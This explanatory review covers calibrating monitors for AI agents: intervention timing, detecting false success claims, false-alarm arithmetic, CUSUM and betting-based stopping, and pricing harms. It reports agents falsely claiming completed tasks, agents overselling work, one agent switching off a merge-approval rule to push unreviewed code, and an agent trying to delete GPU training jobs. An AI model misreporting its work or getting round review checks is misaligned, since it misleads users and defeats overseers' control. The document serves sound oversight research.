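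A developer might try to teach a monitor when to intervene by having people mark the right moments. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested whether people agree on those moments. Three trained annotators read the same 56 actions by a Claude agent fixing a bug in an astronomy library. They followed the same written instructions to mark where the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or clarify something.

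The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but never all flagged the same one. Two pairs each had three flagged actions in common, compared with about 0.9 and 2.1 expected by chance. The third pair had none in common, compared with 1.6 expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement only by chance.

Language models did poorly at the same job. GPT-5.4 mini never flagged an action. GPT-5.4 and Claude did, but in the main comparison neither scored above 0.22 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude's results also varied between tests with the same settings. When asked where the agent should reconsider its approach, it flagged 6 actions and scored 0.55 in an earlier test, but flagged 13 and scored 0.22 in the main comparison. These scores mean little, because they compare the models with just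 one annotator, and the other annotators would have scored badly too.

The agent in this run eventually fixed the bug without interruption, so interrupting it might have saved time but could not have turned a failure into a success. The annotators may have disagreed partly because there was no right answer. Three people and one run are also too few to show how much people disagree in general.

The "saturation trap" in the title refers to a monitor that tracked the agent's simulated frustration and raised alarms on 39 to 83 percent of actions. Modgil has since corrected the explanation. Because of how the software worked, the simulated frustration could only rise, so the result shows a fault in the monitor and is not evidence about agents.

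People agree more when the question is clearer. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act or hold back. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.54, and it fell to 0.44 when they also had to choose the type of response. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator and a set of fixed rules agreed almost perfectly on when to intervene, scoring 0.90 on a similar scale. But people can agree on a rule that doesn't help the agent. For failure alarms, the outcomes of each option are a better guide than people's opinions about whether to intervene.

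Zhao and colleagues trained a small monitor on a compromise between opinions and measured outcomes. GPT-5.5 saw how each recorded run continued and judged whether an intervention would have helped, and people then rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed. The monitor learned to predict these judgements from the run so far. The coding agent solved 22 of 50 tasks with this monitor, and 18 with one trained on judgements GPT-5.5 made without seeing what happened next. A technical change to the same monitor had also reduced the number of solved tasks by four, so this difference could be noise.

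Of that monitor's 242 interventions, Zhao and colleagues judged 109 helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The versions that solved fewer tasks raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a coding agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, but an error the monitor misses takes effect.

### Agents that wrongly report success

To learn from outcomes, a developer has to know whether the agent succeeded, and agents often report success after failing. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one case, an airline agent told a customer it had updated a reservation and issued a $686 refund, but the database had no record of either.

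Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. The agents failed 1,730 tasks and wrongly claimed success in 616 of those, or 36 percent. The share was nearly half for airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent for telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telephone support was the only setting with such a check, so other differences could explain the gap.

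Five language models then judged whether agents had completed their tasks. The best judge separated false from real success with an AUROC of 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise it. The agents' confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier that learned word patterns from labelled runs reached 0.83 on new tasks. On AppWorld, where coding agents use simulated apps, a classifier given only the sequence of tool calls reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54.

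Advani also reports that if people review the 10 percent of runs with the highest scores, the classifier finds 72 percent of false successes and the best judge only 13 percent. This comparison is biased against the judge because false successes were more common in its test. The published precision and recall imply that they made up about 45 percent of the runs in the judge's test and about 7 percent in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of the runs in its test could have found only about 22 percent of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false success is, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence.

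Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, got much better results from language-model judges. They gave three small open models tasks, some of them impossible, such as reading a missing file, and looked for reports that falsely claimed the task was done. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. A small classifier that used the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, reached 0.91 to 0.93. All the judges in both studies were available by the end of 2025, so newer models may do better.

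Advani's classifier needed labelled examples from each field, and its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding between 50 and 100 new examples of each kind raised it to about 0.8. Xu and colleagues' classifier needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

Xu and colleagues also used their classifier to interrupt agents. When the estimated risk passed 50 percent, the system told the agent to check its claims against what it had done. With a prompt that urged the agent not to give up, false reports fell from 81 to 20 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 58 to 18 percent for Gemma 3. However, asking for honesty at the start, with no monitor, lowered them to 33 percent for Qwen3-8B and 38 percent for Gemma 3. They don't report how often the checks disrupted runs that would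 have succeeded.

The most direct solution is to check the result itself. In a case from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent recorded three video clips when the user had asked for one. Two other judges accepted the run, but a verifier that could inspect the machine found the extra clips. This kind of check runs after the agent has stopped, so a false alarm leads to a database query or a look at some files and doesn't disrupt any work. Even a classifier that is wrong half the time can be worth using to decide which runs to check.

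### What to train and test a monitor on

A monitor that controls an agent should be trained on the outcomes of the responses it can choose, all measured from the same point in the run. It should predict the utility of continuing and of each response separately, so that it can also identify when to abandon the run. For alarms about dangerous actions, the utility has to include the harm an action could do, and trials should take place in a copy of the environment where actions can't cause real harm.

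These measurements apply to one combination of agent, helper and response. They may no longer hold if the developer switches to a better agent or changes what a stronger model receives in a handoff. The developer still needs to measure outcomes when the false-alarm rate is low, even with a statistical guarantee as in *Learn then Bet*, because the response to a correct alarm can still be useless.

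The decisive test is to run the monitor live on new tasks and score the results with independent checks instead of the agent's own reports. The monitor should do better than never intervening, always intervening, and intervening equally often at random. It should also beat random interventions when attempts at the same task are compared. Otherwise, it may only be separating hard tasks from easy ones, which the developer could have done before the agent started.

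## How many false alarms can a long task bear?

A monitor that is nearly always right about single actions can still interrupt most long runs, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. If the monitor flags a share f of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)^n

In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, a run with 50 checks has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A run with 500 checks has an 87 percent chance and averages two false alarms. Keeping the chance below 5 percent over 500 checks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent per check, one-fortieth of the measured rate. A developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to be 95 percent sure of reaching that rate.

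An ordinary coding session involves roughly fifty checks. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The sessions contain 2 million tool calls, or about 111 per session, and a little under half of those are shell commands, which Claude Code's classifier normally checks. A 500-check task therefore has about as many checks as ten average sessions, which is plausible for an agent that works overnight.

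In the same data, users interrupted agents in 4.5 percent of turns, which works out to about 0.6 interruptions per session. A monitor that makes 50 checks per session with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent would add 0.2 false alarms per session, or one for every three interruptions by the user.

### When false alarms cluster

The formula assumes that each error is independent of the last, but real errors often cluster, for instance when a classifier keeps flagging uploads to the same unfamiliar storage location. They then interrupt fewer runs:

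share of runs with a false alarm = (average number per run)/(average number in the runs that have any)

If a monitor checks each run 500 times and 0.4 percent of checks raise a false alarm, the average is two false alarms per run, even if they are concentrated in some of the runs. For example, if every affected run has five false alarms, only 40 percent of runs are affected.

Three false alarms in a row are enough to make Claude Code fall back to asking the user. If false alarms were independent, this would happen in about one in 31,000 runs of 500 checks. A user who sees this fallback during harmless work has therefore almost certainly run into the same error three times.

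False-alarm rates also differ between users. Suppose half of them face a rate of 0.8 percent per check and the other half face no false alarms. The average is still 0.4 percent, but false alarms interrupt 98 percent of 500-check runs for the first half and 49 percent overall, compared with 87 percent if every user faced the average rate.

Anthropic's customer Gusto saw denials, whether correct or mistaken, in only about 10 percent of sessions, while the formula predicts false alarms alone in 18 percent of 50-check sessions. Clustering and differences between users may help explain the gap, and many of Gusto's sessions may also be short.

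The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than n × f, however the errors cluster. A false alarm rate of 0.01 percent per check therefore keeps that chance to at most 5 percent over 500 checks, even if the developer doesn't know the pattern.

### What one false alarm costs

Two false alarms may barely affect a run or ruin it, depending on what the system does after each one. The table is for a 500-minute task with 500 checked actions, each taking one minute. The task length and the delays in the second column are assumptions. The last column gives the highest false-alarm rate per check that keeps the average total delay within 25 minutes, or 5 percent of the run.

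| Response to a false alarm | Cost of each one (assumed) | Average cost per run at 0.4% per check | Tolerable rate per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent retry | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.5% |
| Pause until a person answers promptly | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.33% |
| Roll back to a recent checkpoint | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.25% |
| Restart from the first step | All work so far, with an instant reset | 1,105 minutes | 0.02% |
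| Pause until a person answers the next morning | 480 minutes | 960 minutes | 0.01% |
| End the run for good | The whole task | 87% of runs lost | 0.01% (5% of runs lost) |

The figure in the restart row is so high because the new attempt can set off a false alarm too. At a rate of 0.4 percent per check, an agent would need 1,605 checks on average to get through 500 in a row without a false alarm. The 2.0 to 3.3 percent limit for restarting robots was a rate per run. Spread over 500 checks, it would be less than 0.01 percent per check.

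The first row is probably too low, because a refused action sometimes derails a run. A fuller price is

price of a false alarm = delay + (chance that it makes the run fail) × (cost of a failed run)

If one false block in 100 spoiled a run that would have succeeded, and a failed run wasted 500 minutes, the average time lost per false block would rise from 2 minutes to 7. In *TACT-Bench*, nearly every conversation with a permanent false block failed, so each such block lost close to a whole task. For a long run, the chance that the agent still finishes its task after a denial matters more than the minutes lost to the denial itself, but Anthropic hasn't published how often this happens in Claude Code.

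### Setting a limit for the whole run

A developer can choose how many good runs the monitor may interrupt and set the threshold to match, rather than keep lowering the false alarm rate per check. *E-valuator* does this with a sample of successful runs. It records the highest risk score in each run, then picks a threshold that few of those scores exceed. Each run counts once, however many checks it contains, and the scores within a run can depend on each other in any way.

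To limit false alarms to 5 percent of successful runs with 95 percent confidence, *E-valuator* needs a sample of at least 59 successful runs. For a limit of 1 percent, it needs 299. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm, so it stays within the limit but misses every failing run.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, published in August, built a monitor of this kind for agents that operate a desktop computer. At each step it combines six signals into a score S, which is higher the less the step resembles those in successful runs. The signals include how much text the agent produces, whether it keeps returning to the same screen, and phrases such as "going in circles" in its reasoning. The monitor then updates a running total W:

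W after the step = the larger of 0 and (W before + S − 0.5)

The monitor raises an alarm when its running total, W, reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main test. One strange step with a score of 5 adds 4.5 to W, and nine ordinary steps that each score 0 remove that amount. But if every step scores 1.5, W reaches the threshold on the seventeenth step. Statisticians call this method a CUSUM (cumulative sum), and factories have long used it to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

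Kumar and colleagues choose the threshold by starting with a very high one and lowering it in stages. They stop when they can no longer be 95 percent confident, based on successful runs set aside for this purpose, that false alarms stay within the limit. This step requires no examples of failure.

The agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It completed 290 and failed 71. The table shows what the monitor did at three limits.

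| Chosen limit on false alarms | Successful runs falsely flagged | Failed runs flagged | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10 percent limit, there were 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. On runs not used to choose the threshold, the monitor caught 41 percent of failures, while a much simpler alarm that only added up the agent's output caught 34 percent. At the 5 percent limit, the simpler alarm did slightly better, so the monitor may mostly be detecting agents that take unusually long.

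### What CURA's alarms were worth

If the system stopped every flagged run, at a threshold that gave false alarms on 10 percent of successful runs, the agent would complete 72.3 percent of tasks instead of 80.3 percent. It would use 28 percent fewer tokens overall, and about a fifth fewer per completed task. That may be worthwhile for someone who can retry the unfinished tasks, but not for someone who needed those particular tasks done.

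Kumar and colleagues also tried getting help for the agent instead of stopping it. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with the threshold for the 20 percent limit. After an alarm, Claude Opus 5 looked at the task and the recent steps, then wrote a short correction or ordered a new plan, at most twice per run. The alarm sounded in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded.

The monitor would also have interrupted 46 of the 290 successful runs. When Kumar and colleagues reran those tasks with the same kind of help, 38 succeeded again and eight failed. With 23 successes gained and eight lost, the total rises from 290 to 305. Taken at face value, these results give a recovery rate of 32 percent and a disruption rate of 2.8 percent. At those rates, the monitor would break even if the agent failed about 8 percent of its tasks. The agent failed 20 percent, so the monitor would be well worth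 having.

That calculation is biased in the monitor's favor. All 70 failures got a fresh attempt, including those with no alarm, and some would have succeeded on a second try anyway. But the 244 successes without an alarm kept their original result. If 6 percent of those had failed when repeated, the gain of 15 would disappear. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that chance could explain a good part of the changed outcomes, and that they didn't compare the alarms with help given at random moments. The experiment shows that a monitor can limit the use of an expensive helper without obviously harming good runs, but it doesn't show how many of the 23 recoveries the monitor caused.

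### Stopping a run by betting against it

*Learn then Bet*, from November 2026, also adds up evidence over a run, but uses plain rules instead of a score. A language model generated conditions to watch for, such as repeated failed commands, and a search through 5,356 variants selected a monitor with seven rules. At each step, the monitor outputs yes if any rule applies and no otherwise.

A single yes is weak evidence that a run will fail. In about nine in ten of the successful runs used for training, the share of yes answers never rose above 68 percent after step 50. In 40 percent of the failed runs, it never fell below 88 percent. The system therefore combines evidence across steps. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.065 after each yes and by 0.77 after each no, and stops the run if the score reaches 100. That takes about 73 steps if every answer is yes and about 190 if 88 percent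 are. If 78 percent are, the score slowly shrinks.

The reason for betting is Ville's inequality. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 percent chance of ever turning one dollar into 100, no matter how long they play. So if the bets are no better than fair on successful runs, extra steps can't push the false-alarm rate above the limit.

The test used Ministral 3, a small model, on coding tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The system learned from 180 runs and then judged 120 others, 22 of which had succeeded.

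| | Let continue | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 19 | 3 |
| Failed runs | 69 | 29 |

Stopping those 32 runs saved 34 percent of the tokens. The monitor raised false alarms on three of the 22 successful runs (13.6 percent), but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 35 percent. The agent would have solved 19 tasks instead of 22, using 24 percent fewer tokens per solved task.

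Ninety-one percent of the stops were correct, mainly because this agent fails so often. If the agent succeeded nine times in ten and the monitor's two error rates stayed the same, four out of five stops would end a run that was going to succeed.

### When the guarantees stop applying

All three methods assume that future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Learn then Bet* assumes this separately for successful and failed runs, and also assumes that its learned rules would behave much the same if a few training runs were replaced. A computer has checked its proofs, which rules out errors in the mathematics, but the assumptions may not hold for a given agent.

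An alarm limit can quickly become unreliable when the agent or its work changes. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the planning model with a stronger one, the false-alarm rate of the unchanged monitor tripled. A developer who switches models has to collect new successful runs before relying on the old limit again. A new tool with different error messages, or a customer with much longer tasks, could also raise the false-alarm rate, even if nobody decided to change the agent.

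Small samples weaken the guarantee even when nothing changes. The training data for *Learn then Bet* held only 34 successful runs, so the paper's simplified formula gives a limit of about 36 percent at best, well above the 13.6 percent observed.

The limit is also an average over all successful runs. A monitor that interrupts 5 percent of them could interrupt half of the runs on one kind of task and almost none on the others. The limit also covers only the first alarm in a run. The threshold was set using successful runs that had no interruptions, and a run is no longer comparable to those once the system has sent a correction or restored a checkpoint.

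None of the guarantees requires a monitor to catch any failures. *CURA* missed every failure on media-player and document tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly and confidently with the wrong result.

A developer could calibrate a danger monitor the same way, using harmless runs instead of successful ones. This would limit how often the monitor interrupts harmless work, but whether those interruptions are worthwhile depends on how much harm there is to find.

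### Most danger alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful (an assumed figure), and that the monitor catches 83 percent of harmful actions and flags 0.4 percent of harmless ones, as Claude Code's classifier did. A million actions then include 100 harmful ones. The monitor flags 83 of these, along with about 4,000 harmless actions, so only 2 percent of its alarms are correct. In general, with b as the harmful share of actions and R as recall,

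false alarms per correct alarm = f × (1 − b)/(R × b)

Here there are 48 false alarms for each correct one, so acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if one correct alarm prevents more harm than 48 false alarms cause.

The monitor is still useful, because the risk of harm also grows over a long run. Without the monitor, a 500-action run has a 5 percent chance of including a harmful action. The monitor cuts the chance that one gets through to about 0.8 percent.

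Anthropic's estimate of recall rests on only 52 actions, but this uncertainty has little effect on the ratio, which would be 57 if recall were 70 percent and 44 if it were 91 percent. The share of harmful actions matters far more. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the ratio would be about ten times higher.

A test with many dangerous actions can therefore make alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment in which Claude Code was given chores such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs, with instructions of varying clarity. Graders judged 142 of its 253 actions to be unsafe. Auto mode stopped 27 of the unsafe actions and 22 of the 111 safe ones. It performed far worse than in Anthropic's test, but 55 percent of its alarms were correct because more than half of the actions were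 unsafe. If only one action in 10,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each correct one.

### How often coding agents misbehave

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives one of the few measurements from real work. Zhang and others at Transluce, a research organisation, had Claude Opus 5 read 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Claude looked for monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and overselling, where an agent makes its work look more finished or better tested than it is. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant or the consequences were serious.

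| Severe cases, share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, an agent needed another person's approval to merge its changes into a project's main branch. It switched off the requirement, merged the code and switched the requirement back on. The project's software then deployed the unreviewed code automatically.

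These are rates per session, but the monitor's error rates are per action. SWE-chat sessions average 111 tool calls in the current release. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) used an earlier release, closer in size to Zhang's set, and counted 355,942 calls in 5,851 sessions, or 61 per session. If each severe case of monitor evasion involved one harmful action, the rate would be between one in 3,200 and one in 5,800 actions. Anyone who mistook the session rate of 1.9 percent for a rate per action would conclude that four out of five alarms are correct, when the true share would be about 3 to 6 percent.

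Even the corrected rate is uncertain. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that a single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, perhaps because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for the agent to break. Without those cases, the rate would be about half as high. Some other users may have been content to skip the usual checks. But the rate could also be too low, because the study didn't look for other harms, such as deleted files or leaked data, and one session can contain several harmful actions.

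The rate seems to be much lower elsewhere. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding runs in about five months. It raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests. That is at most one run in 10,000, or roughly one action in a million. The monitor may have missed cases, and it used a different definition of harm. Even so, a developer who uses a rate measured on another company's agents could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

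The table gives the smallest harm worth preventing, measured in hours of delay and calculated from Claude Code's error rates and the assumed costs from the 500-check task.

| Cost of one false alarm (assumed) | One harmful action in 3,200 | One in 10,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (a retry) | 0.5 hours | 1.6 hours | 160 hours |
| 15 minutes (a prompt answer) | 4 hours | 12 hours | 1,200 hours |
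| 500 minutes (a lost run) | 130 hours | 400 hours | 40,000 hours |

### Matching the response to the stakes

The table amounts to a rule. A system should respond to an alarm when

(chance that the alarm is correct) × (harm averted) > (chance that it is false) × (price of a false alarm)

Block-and-continue passes this test for almost any harm worse than a messed-up file, even if 98 percent of the alarms are false. Ending the run passes only if the harm is very large or the alarm is much more reliable than those in the example. If the agent can do the same damage by another route, blocking one action averts less harm than was threatened, which favours pausing the agent over letting it retry when the stakes are high.

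A system can respond differently to different alarms. Suppose only ten of the 500 checks concern irreversible actions, such as deleting a shared database, and that nearly all the serious harm comes from those. Then one in 200 of these actions is harmful, instead of one in 10,000. With the same error rates, there would be about one false alarm for each correct one. The system could pause for a person only when one of those ten checks raises an alarm, which would interrupt only about 4 percent of harmless runs.

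The error rates would probably change, because an irreversible action looks dangerous even when the user wants it. If the monitor flagged 2 percent of harmless irreversible actions, there would be almost five false alarms per correct alarm, and 18 percent of harmless runs would pause. That ratio is still far better than 48 to one, and a person could reasonably read each alarm.

OpenAI's monitor for its most persistent internal model, which works for very long periods, examines the whole run so far. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and later tuned it to interrupt less. Starting cautious makes sense when a false alarm only delays the work and the developer doesn't yet know how often the model misbehaves. It would make much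 less sense if each alarm ended the run.

Some harms justify finishing fewer tasks. In the example with one harmful action in 10,000, the monitor lowers the share of 500-action runs with an unstopped harmful action from about 5 percent to 0.8 percent. Suppose it also lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points, as stopping flagged runs did in *CURA*. The trade is worthwhile if the harm is at least twice as bad as a failed task. Deleting a scratch file isn't that bad, but losing a customer database is, and preventing it would justify a much larger drop in task success.

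The same rule applies when an agent can do little harm. If it works on a disposable copy of a project, with no network access and nothing private to leak, the worst it can do is waste its own time. No danger alarm then justifies losing a run, and the developer should judge the monitor only by whether it helps the agent finish.

### Are the harms too uncertain to price?

A developer may object that nobody can say how much damage a leaked password will do, since it may never be used or may let an attacker into the whole company. Multiplying such an uncertain figure by a harmful share that is itself uncertain by a factor of hundreds can look like false precision.

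Putting a value on preventing a harmful action is difficult, but every threshold implies one. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the second stage of Claude Code's classifier avoids about 7,800 false alarms for every additional harmful action it lets through. Using the second stage makes sense only if an average harmful action does less harm than 7,800 false alarms, and running the classifier at all makes sense only if it does more harm than 48. At 2 minutes per false alarm, this implies that an average harmful action is as bad as between 1.6 and 260 hours of lost time.

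Anthropic probably never did this calculation, and prompt fatigue was another reason for it to avoid false alarms. But the range is still useful because people can disagree with it. A team whose agents can reach a production database may well think 260 hours is too low, and should then use a stricter check for actions on that database.

A rough estimate of the harm is often enough to choose a response. If a harm is worth between 10 and 300 hours, the one-in-10,000 column supports a retry across the whole range, asking a person across nearly all of it, and losing a run nowhere in it. A more precise estimate could change the choice only near the bottom of the range.

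Some harms can also be priced fairly directly. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to shut down processes and delete jobs, which would have destroyed training in progress on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. If this had destroyed a day's work on 300 GPUs at $2 per hour each (assumed figures), the loss would have been $14,400, not counting the time needed to restart the jobs.

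For other harms, a developer may prefer a fixed rule. Claude Code's classifier never approves sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. Users can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so the loss from a false alarm is the time it takes a person to do the step by hand.
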